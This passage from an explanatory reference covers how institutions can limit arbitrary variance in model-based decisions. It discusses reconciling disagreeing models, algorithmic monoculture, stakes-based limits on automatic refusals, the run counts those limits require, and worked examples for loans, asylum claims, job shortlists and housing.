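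4. **Correct the worse model.** A was 17.5 points too high on average, so the bank lowers A's prediction for each of the 120 by that amount.
5. **Repeat** until the models differ by more than the margin for only a small share of people.

The true rate can't be close to both 80 and 60 per cent, so comparing the predictions with outcomes must show that at least one model is off by 10 points or more. Correcting that model lowers its average squared error by the group's share of all cases times the square of the gap between its prediction and the true rate, here 0.12 × 0.175² = 0.0037. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

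Roth and colleagues prove that two parties who accept the same data and are willing to improve their models will end up disagreeing about few people. Earlier studies found that equally accurate models can still disagree. This happens because developers usually search within one type of model, such as decision trees of limited depth, and a corrected model may not belong to that type.

This weakens the second bank's defence that its model was as accurate as any it could have had. If the developer had a second model that disagreed with it about many people, the disagreement showed where at least one of them could be improved. By Creel and Hellman's standard, ignoring such an easy improvement would make the decision arbitrary. Joan would then have a better objection than the fact that another model happened to decide in her favour, though a corrected model might still decide against her.

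The procedure works quickly in practice. Behzad and colleagues ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models from five datasets. It finished within seven rounds every time, although the theoretical limit was at least 344, and it nearly always eliminated disagreements of more than 20 percentage points. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* adapted the method to pools of 25 models and cut disagreement by 90 to 99.8 per cent. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.7 per cent to a gain of 2.6 per cent.

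### What reconciliation leaves unsettled

Getting models to agree is easier than making them accurate. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain with one where God picked half the days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those. Nobody could use weather records to tell these worlds apart. Similarly, two models can agree about Joan and both be wrong. In the tests with 25 models, reconciliation removed almost all the disagreement but brought predictions only 1 to 5 per cent closer to the outcomes of similar people.

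Two models may also still disagree about some people after they have been reconciled. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the last 1 per cent on whom the models differ. They can't say which prediction is right for him, but there are so few people like him that an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

Reconciling more than two models can reintroduce arbitrariness, because the result can depend on the order in which the developer reconciles them. On one income dataset, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On COMPAS data, the remaining ambiguity differed by more than 10 percentage points between some pairs of orders.

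Better probabilities can even lead to worse decisions, as Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove. Applied to lending, their example has one group of 50 people who will all default and another of 50 who will all repay, and a bank that lends if the predicted chance of repayment is above one half:

| | Prediction for the 50 who default | Prediction for the 50 who repay | Wrong decisions | Squared error |
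|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Model A after correction | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.36 |

Half of the 100 people repay. Model A's average prediction of 0.3 is too low, so Reconcile adds 0.2 to every prediction. The squared error falls, but the defaulters now get loans, while the people who would repay still don't. The example is extreme, since both models rank the two groups in the wrong order. Du and colleagues offer a version of Reconcile that also checks the predictions against the decisions they lead to.

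The greatest practical difficulty may be getting the data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment data for the people it refused. In immigration cases, usually no later event shows whether an applicant met the legal criteria, so the office would need experts to decide a sample of cases carefully.

### Choosing a model for a reason

When several models remain, the developer can choose between them using another criterion. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but among applicants who would repay, one approves 60 per cent of women and 75 per cent of men, while the other approves 68 and 70 per cent. A bank that picks the second because its gap is smaller has a reason for its choice, rather than leaving it to chance in training. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, argues that the law should require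 developers to search for less discriminatory models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) suggests that American lenders, employers and housing providers may already have that duty.

The search has drawbacks even if accuracy stays the same. The bank needs to know applicants' sex or race to measure the gap, and a small measured gap may be due to chance. With 500 women and 500 men who would repay, the gap has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the bank should check the chosen model on fresh data. Some men who would have got a loan under the first model also won't get one under the second.

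The reason also concerns groups and may not settle individual cases. Singh and Castillo's 78 models, chosen for small gaps between groups, still gave conflicting results for about 30 per cent of prisoners. If the second bank's less discriminatory models give conflicting results for Joan, the bank still needs a vote, a reviewer or a random choice.

### When every institution is consistent

Making decisions more consistent can also turn one model's mistake into systemic exclusion, where every institution refuses the same person. Suppose ten banks use the same language model in the same way, and Martin, who would repay, applies to all of them. Each run has a 70 per cent chance of refusing him. If each bank runs his file once, the chance that all ten refuse him is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. If each follows the majority of five runs, the chance is 17 per cent, and with eleven runs it is 44 per cent.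 With 101 runs, all ten will almost certainly refuse him.

Reconciliation could have a similar effect. Banks that pooled their data and reconciled their models would make nearly the same predictions. These would probably be more accurate, so fewer people would be harmed by a mistake, but those who were would face the same one at every bank. Ganesh and colleagues note that decisions can converge even when developers share only some of their design choices.

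*Monoculture or Multiplicity* compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, to test how far they agree. The results lay between the extremes of monoculture and multiplicity. Some applicants may therefore be rejected by almost every model, while the outcome for others may depend on which model an institution uses.

Some researchers are less worried about uniformity. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against a quick analogy with agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which gave the first mathematical definition of this kind of convergence, accepts that universal rejection is sometimes justified, as when someone who hasn't passed the bar exam wants to practise law. If Martin would default, all ten refusals are correct, so the objection to uniformity is strongest when the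 shared model is often wrong.

Banks can also be consistent without copying one another if each draws one model at random and uses it for all its applicants, as Black and colleagues suggested. If ten banks did this independently and 30 per cent of the equally good models would approve Martin, the chance that all ten banks would refuse him would again be 2.8 per cent. The banks would give up any accuracy a vote could have added, and many people would dislike the random choice. The benefit also depends on the models producing different decisions about Martin.

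An immigration office has no competitors, so choosing its model at random would not give a wrongly refused applicant another chance. It has much more reason to take a majority vote across model outputs, check for shared errors and send disputed cases to an official.

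## Criteria for acceptable variance

Voting, abstention and reconciliation can reduce variance in decisions, but an institution still has to decide how much variance to accept. The criteria below are this reference's own proposal. No regulator has adopted them, and in places they are stricter than the law. Each is based on an argument or experiment described earlier.

### Decisions on the merits and scarce goods

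An institution should first ask whether approving one person means refusing another. If it doesn't, the decision should depend only on whether the person meets the criteria, not on chance. A teacher who marks essays by throwing dice wrongs the students because every essay could have been marked properly. The same reasoning applies to residence permits, disability benefits and most loans. It also applies to punishment, since a court can give equally guilty people equal sentences.

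Joan has a weaker complaint than someone entitled to a permit, because the bank doesn't owe her a loan. She can still object that the bank risked her interests to save the cost of a few model runs. Her weaker complaint is a reason to set a more lenient limit on variance for loans than for permits, but not a reason to leave the outcome to a random draw.

If approving one person means refusing another, as when there are only ten interview slots, the institution may hold an explicit lottery among people with similarly strong claims, provided the lottery meets the conditions for fairness. Sampling noise can't replace that lottery, because nobody chose the odds it gives each person.

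Some decisions raise both questions. A housing office first decides who qualifies for a flat, which is a matter of merit, and then which qualified applicant gets the vacant one.

### A limit on automatic refusals

Under the proposed rule for decisions on the merits, an institution may refuse someone automatically only if their probability of a favourable outcome, across runs and equally good models, is below a set limit. The limit should fall as the stakes rise. Anyone at or above the limit gets a decision from a person or, if nobody is available, the favourable outcome.

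The rule is stricter about refusals than approvals because Joan would bear the loss from a wrongful refusal, even though she had no say in how many times the bank ran her file. When a borrower defaults, the loss falls on the bank, which chose the system.

Singh and Castillo defend their lowest-score policy for Catalan prisoners in a similar way. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour, so the assessment is inherently uncertain, and they think the prisoner should get the benefit of the doubt. Prisoners also can't see the scoring rules, which makes it almost impossible for them to show that an equally good model would have rated them lower. The policy gives them the lower score without their having to object. But releasing a dangerous prisoner harms other people, not just the prison service. When a mistaken approval could hurt a third party,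 referring the case to a person is better than approving it by default.

A simple calculation shows why the limit should depend on the stakes. Suppose a review costs *r*, a wrong refusal does harm *h*, and the reviewer would catch the mistake. If the chance that the refusal is wrong is *p*, refusing without a review does expected harm of *p* × *h*. The review is worth its cost when this exceeds *r*, so

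limit = *r* / *h*.

The figures below are invented, and people will disagree about how to price such harms. The order of the rows is easier to defend than the amounts.

| Decision | Cost of a review | Harm of a wrong refusal | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a consumer loan | £20 | £200 | 10% |
| Stopping a disability benefit | £50 | £1,000 | 5% |
| Refusing parole | £100 | £10,000 | 1% |
| Refusing asylum | £500 | £500,000 | 0.1% |

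The calculation treats the favourable probability as the chance that a refusal is wrong. The two can differ, because a model can be wrong about someone on every run. The limit therefore controls only the risk from variance, and errors that repeat on every run need a separate check.

### How many runs it takes

An institution can't observe a favourable probability directly. If an applicant's true probability is *L*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all unfavourable is (1 − *L*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the probability is below *L*, the institution needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

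*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *L*) ≈ 3 / *L*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *L*, ln(1 − *L*) is close to −*L*. If none of *n* runs is favourable, the 95 per cent upper bound on the favourable probability is about 3/*n*. A limit of 5 per cent therefore requires about 60 runs, or 59 by the exact formula, which gives 29 runs for a limit of 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

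A small number of runs shows little. Ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a probability of up to 26 per cent that any one run gives a favourable decision. The same arithmetic applies to tests of a whole system. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five decision models by sending each one the same 50 comparisons between answers twice, and four of the models gave the same decision both times on every comparison. For those four, the true disagreement rate on such comparisons could still be as high as 6 per cent.

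The test also refers some fairly clear cases. An applicant with a 2 per cent probability of a favourable result is well under a 5 per cent limit, but has a 70 per cent chance of at least one favourable result in 59 runs. An institution can allow an occasional favourable result if it does more runs. Allowing one in 93 runs, or two in 124, gives the same 95 per cent confidence. With 124 runs and two favourable results allowed, the chance of referring this applicant falls to about 45 per cent.

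The runs must be independent. If the software returns a stored answer or reuses the same seed, 59 runs provide no more information than one. The runs should also vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the permitted answers, because otherwise that order will bias all 59 in the same way.

When a scoring model always gives the same answer, variance can be measured by comparing equally good models instead of repeated runs. Frohnapfel and colleagues show that how a developer produces these models matters more than how many there are. In an artificial dataset where half the people had unpredictable outcomes, 10,000 models trained on one fixed sample missed much of the conflict between predictions, while 200 models trained on different resamples found most of it. On COMPAS data, 500 models detected conflicting predictions for 48 per cent of people, compared with 52 per cent for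 a complete set of over two million.

### Thresholds that others have used

Several researchers have built systems that decline to answer when models disagree. The systems' thresholds differ widely, and none was meant as a general limit on refusals.

Cooper and colleagues require a self-consistency of at least 0.75 among 101 models, which lets up to 14 of them differ from the majority, but say that the right threshold depends on the task. In one experiment on predicting income, a single random forest was wrong for about 17 per cent of people. The error rate was close to 40 per cent on the cases where the ensemble gave no answer and 8 per cent on the rest. Referring cases on which models disagree can therefore keep many mistakes out of automatic decisions.

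*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test instead. Its ensemble gives a prediction only if a majority that large would be unlikely from fair coin tosses, at the 5 per cent significance level. With 20 models, 15 votes are enough, but with five, even a unanimous vote is not, so the ensemble never gives a prediction. With ten or more models, no two ensembles gave opposite predictions for anyone in the test data. Ensembles of 20 gave no prediction in 2.3 per cent of cases on Taiwanese credit data and 16.5 per cent on a much smaller German credit dataset.

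This test establishes which answer is more common, but the other answer may still occur often. As the number of models grows, a smaller majority becomes significant. With 100 models, 61 matching answers are enough, so a bank could refuse someone even though 39 models gave a favourable answer. It would refuse Martin, whose probability of a favourable answer is 0.3, almost every time.

The last column of the table below shows the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on a person's probability of a favourable decision, given a refusal that only just met the criterion. The calculation assumes that the models are independent draws from a larger set.

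| Threshold | Most favourable votes compatible with a refusal | Upper bound on the favourable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Castillo: lowest score from 78 models | 0 of 78 | 4% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues: ten models must agree | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Cooper and colleagues: self-consistency of 0.75 | 14 of 101 | 21% |
| Black, Leino and Fredrikson: significant majority | 5 of 20 | 46% |

Only the policy for Catalan prisoners would meet a 5 per cent limit, but its models were not really independent because they came from one search procedure.

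Official standards don't yet give a figure for acceptable variance. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A system could arguably satisfy this by being right 90 per cent of the time every month, even if it was right about different people each month.

Frohnapfel and colleagues find a stronger basis in the Act's documentation rules, which mention accuracy for "specific persons". They argue that developers could meet these rules by measuring how much the predictions of equally good models conflict for each individual. But the rules also mention groups of persons, so a developer might reply that figures for each group are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for people with a high level of conflict, but they don't set a threshold. They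 acknowledge that this recommendation goes beyond the Act.

The European standard meant to explain Article 15 in practical terms is unfinished. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the part on accuracy and robustness as a draft dated January 2027. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to robustness.

### Conditions on the procedure

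A limit is easy to evade if staff can choose which runs to count. Institutions should therefore also meet six procedural conditions:

1. They should fix the number of runs, the settings and the permitted variations before anyone opens a file.
2. They should count every run, so that nobody can rerun a file until it gives the answer they want.
3. They should store the model's version and settings, the text it received and every output. Without these, neither a reviewer nor a court can find out whether chance decided the case.
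4. They should tell people when their case was close. A letter might say that 9 of 29 runs favoured approval and that an officer then made the decision. Otherwise, the applicant will probably argue about whatever reason one run happened to give.
5. They should check whether close cases are more common in some groups than in others. Detecting a difference between 5 and 10 per cent takes more than 400 people in each group.
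6. They should choose their models and make their draws independently of other institutions, so that one model's mistake does not exclude the same person everywhere. An immigration office has no counterpart to be independent of, which is a reason to give it a lower limit.

The files in *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of anti-Muslim bias in language models, could help with the check on groups. One file describes a borderline loan applicant and leaves a space for names associated with different groups. A bank could run such a file with each name and compare the results, but it should run each version many times because a single pair of answers can differ by chance.

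Institutions should also test whether their reviewers judge cases independently of the model's output. A bank could adapt the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, showing some reviewers a run that approved an applicant and others a run that refused the same applicant. If the reviewers' decisions follow the run they saw, the outcome still depends on which run they happened to be shown, even after referral.

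### An asylum claim

*MIRAGE* also includes an ambiguous refugee file. The applicant has documents and applied on time, but suffered no physical harm. If a model would decide in this person's favour in 40 per cent of runs, an office that ran the file once would have a 60 per cent chance of refusing a possible refugee because of random sampling.

Under the proposed rule, this case goes to an official, and the first few runs would almost certainly show that it should. Cases where every run is unfavourable are harder. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the office would need 2,995 unfavourable runs. At 10p each, they would cost about £300, still less than the assumed £500 for a review.

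But the runs would show only that the model is consistent. The office would also need to know that the model's consistent refusals are correct. To show that fewer than 0.1 per cent of them are wrong, officials would have to review about 3,000 without finding a mistake. No system is likely to pass that test, and officials disagree with each other too often to be a reliable check at that level. The office should therefore never let the model refuse anyone. If the model clearly favours 300 of 1,000 claims, the office could consider granting those quickly while officials decide the other 700.

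### A consumer loan

For Joan's loan, the limit is 10 per cent, so the bank runs each file 29 times. It refuses the loan if no run is favourable, approves it if at least 15 are, and sends all other files to a loan officer. The bank can choose to require a majority for approval, since it bears the cost of bad loans.

| Favourable probability | Refused after a single run | Refused automatically after 29 runs | Sent to an officer | Approved automatically |
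|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 56% | 44% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| 0.30 (Martin) | 70% | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 (Joan) | 30% | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

Chance still decides whether the applicant with even odds gets a loan, but the alternative is now a hearing instead of a refusal. Martin will usually get a human decision, which may well be a refusal, but the officer can ask him for more evidence and has to give a reason that doesn't depend on a random number.

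The bank can also reduce the number of close cases by improving its rules. In the *MIRAGE* loan file, the rules set a minimum credit score of 700 and limit debt payments to 36 per cent of income. They require a review if one criterion is marginal and a refusal if at least two are clearly unmet. The applicant has a score of 688 and a ratio of 39 per cent, so two criteria are marginal and neither is clearly unmet. The rules don't cover this combination. Adding a sentence that sends such files to an officer would settle the matter with less effort than 29 runs.

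### A job shortlist

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer can interview ten. Because interviews are scarce, the employer doesn't need to justify each rejection on its own, but it does need a fair way to choose between applicants who are similarly qualified.

The employer asks the model to score all 200 applicants 50 times, varying the order in which they appear. Six make the top ten every time, 12 make it in some runs, and 182 never do. The employer interviews the six and fills the other four places by lot from the 12, giving each a one in three chance. For each of the 182, the upper bound on the chance of making the top ten is 3/50, or 6 per cent.

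The employer could instead weight the draw by how often each of the 12 made the top ten. Jain and colleagues use votes between models in this way. But this frequency doesn't reliably measure how strong a claim each has, and equal chances are also easier to explain and harder to manipulate. If the employer has a good reason to prefer some of the 12, it should state that reason and apply it before the draw.

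A lottery may also help the employer. Jain and colleagues point out that institutions that keep selecting the same candidates can't learn how the others would have done.

### A scarce housing place

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on records of people seeking housing support in St. Louis. The models compared two households at a time and chose which should have priority, and a program turned these choices into a ranking. The choices can contradict one another. For example, a model might put household A before B, B before C, and C before A. Which of the three ranks first then depends on how the program resolves the contradiction.

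A standard measure of this problem is the coefficient of consistency,

*ζ* = 1 − *T* / *T*ₘₐₓ,

where *T* is the number of circular triples and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. Thirty households form 4,060 triples, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. If 168 are, *ζ* is 0.85. If the model tossed a coin for every comparison, about a quarter of the triples would be circular and *ζ* would be about 0.09.

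A ranking can be stable from run to run even if the comparisons behind it contradict each other. Of the three small open models in the study, Qwen produced the most stable rankings on all three housing datasets but had the lowest *ζ* on two of them. Llama had the highest *ζ* on all three but never the most stable rankings. A housing office should therefore check both the stability of the rankings and the consistency of the comparisons.

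Suppose the office has three flats and its staff have placed 20 households in the highest band of need. Over 60 rankings, one household is in the top three every time, eight are there sometimes, and 11 never are. Once a caseworker confirms the priority of the household that is always in the top three, the office gives it a flat. It then draws lots among the eight for the other two flats, so each has a 25 per cent chance.

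The office should treat the 11 more carefully than the employer treats its 182 rejected applicants, because a family without a home has more to lose. A caseworker should read their files before the draw and add anyone whose need the model has underestimated. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their checks can detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent.

### Objections

A bank could make its refusals look stable by comparing its model only with equally good models that are near copies of it, since they will all agree. This is a serious weakness, because Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that their measure of conflict depends on the type of model a developer considers. The set can also be too broad. They admit models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, so some of the conflict they find may come from models that no bank should use. The rule can't remove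 the bank's choice of models, but it can require the bank to choose before seeing any applicant's result, to publish the choice, and to include models trained on different resamples of the data. An auditor could then add models that the bank left out. If one favourable model is enough to prevent an automatic refusal, adding a model can never make refusing easier.

Human decision-makers often vary more than models. *APRES* (2026) cites an experiment at a leading machine-learning conference in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed about accepting 23 per cent of them. Committees of language models were more consistent. This is a good argument for using a model in place of a single official, and the Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) lists improved consistency among the benefits of automation. An institution that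 adopts a model for its consistency still has reason to run it more than once, since further runs can make its decisions more consistent.

The objection is stronger against referral, because the rule sends the hardest cases to reviewers whose decisions vary. Referral is worthwhile only if reviewers can do something the model can't, such as interview the applicant or ask for another document. If they can't, and no third party is at risk, approving the applicant is simpler and less arbitrary.

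A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes any test of variance. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes this pattern in language models that select research papers, which agreed with one another much more than they were correct, so combining their answers could help only a little. RisCanvi, the tool now used in Catalonia, gives the same rating for the same information, yet Singh and Castillo found that it missed 84 per cent of the people who went on to reoffend.

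The limit is therefore necessary but not sufficient, so an institution should also have staff review a random sample of its stable refusals without seeing the model's answer. If they review 60 and find no mistakes, the error rate among stable refusals is probably below 5 per cent. If they find several, the institution should stop automatic refusals until it has a better model. A bank could also lend to a small random sample of the people it would have refused and see how many repay.

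The remaining objection is cost. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 applicants have even odds of either answer, and the rest always get the same answer. Running the model 29 times for every applicant costs £2,900 at 1p a run. An officer reviews about 500 files, which costs £10,000 at £20 each. Even at 10p a run, the total would be under £4 per applicant.

The bank can also stop running a file once its outcome is certain. A file with 15 favourable runs will get the loan, and a file with 15 unfavourable runs and at least one favourable run will be referred. Consistent refusals always need all 29 runs, but most other files need fewer. If the model returns probabilities, the bank may be able to skip most of the repeats. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, verdicts changed only near a probability of 0.5, so a bank that confirmed this pattern on its own files could repeat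 only the files near the cut-off. For scoring models, the developer trains the alternatives once and uses them for every applicant.

Some institutions will still find the tests too expensive, particularly those with few applicants and low limits. They can use the model to approve people and have staff read the other files.
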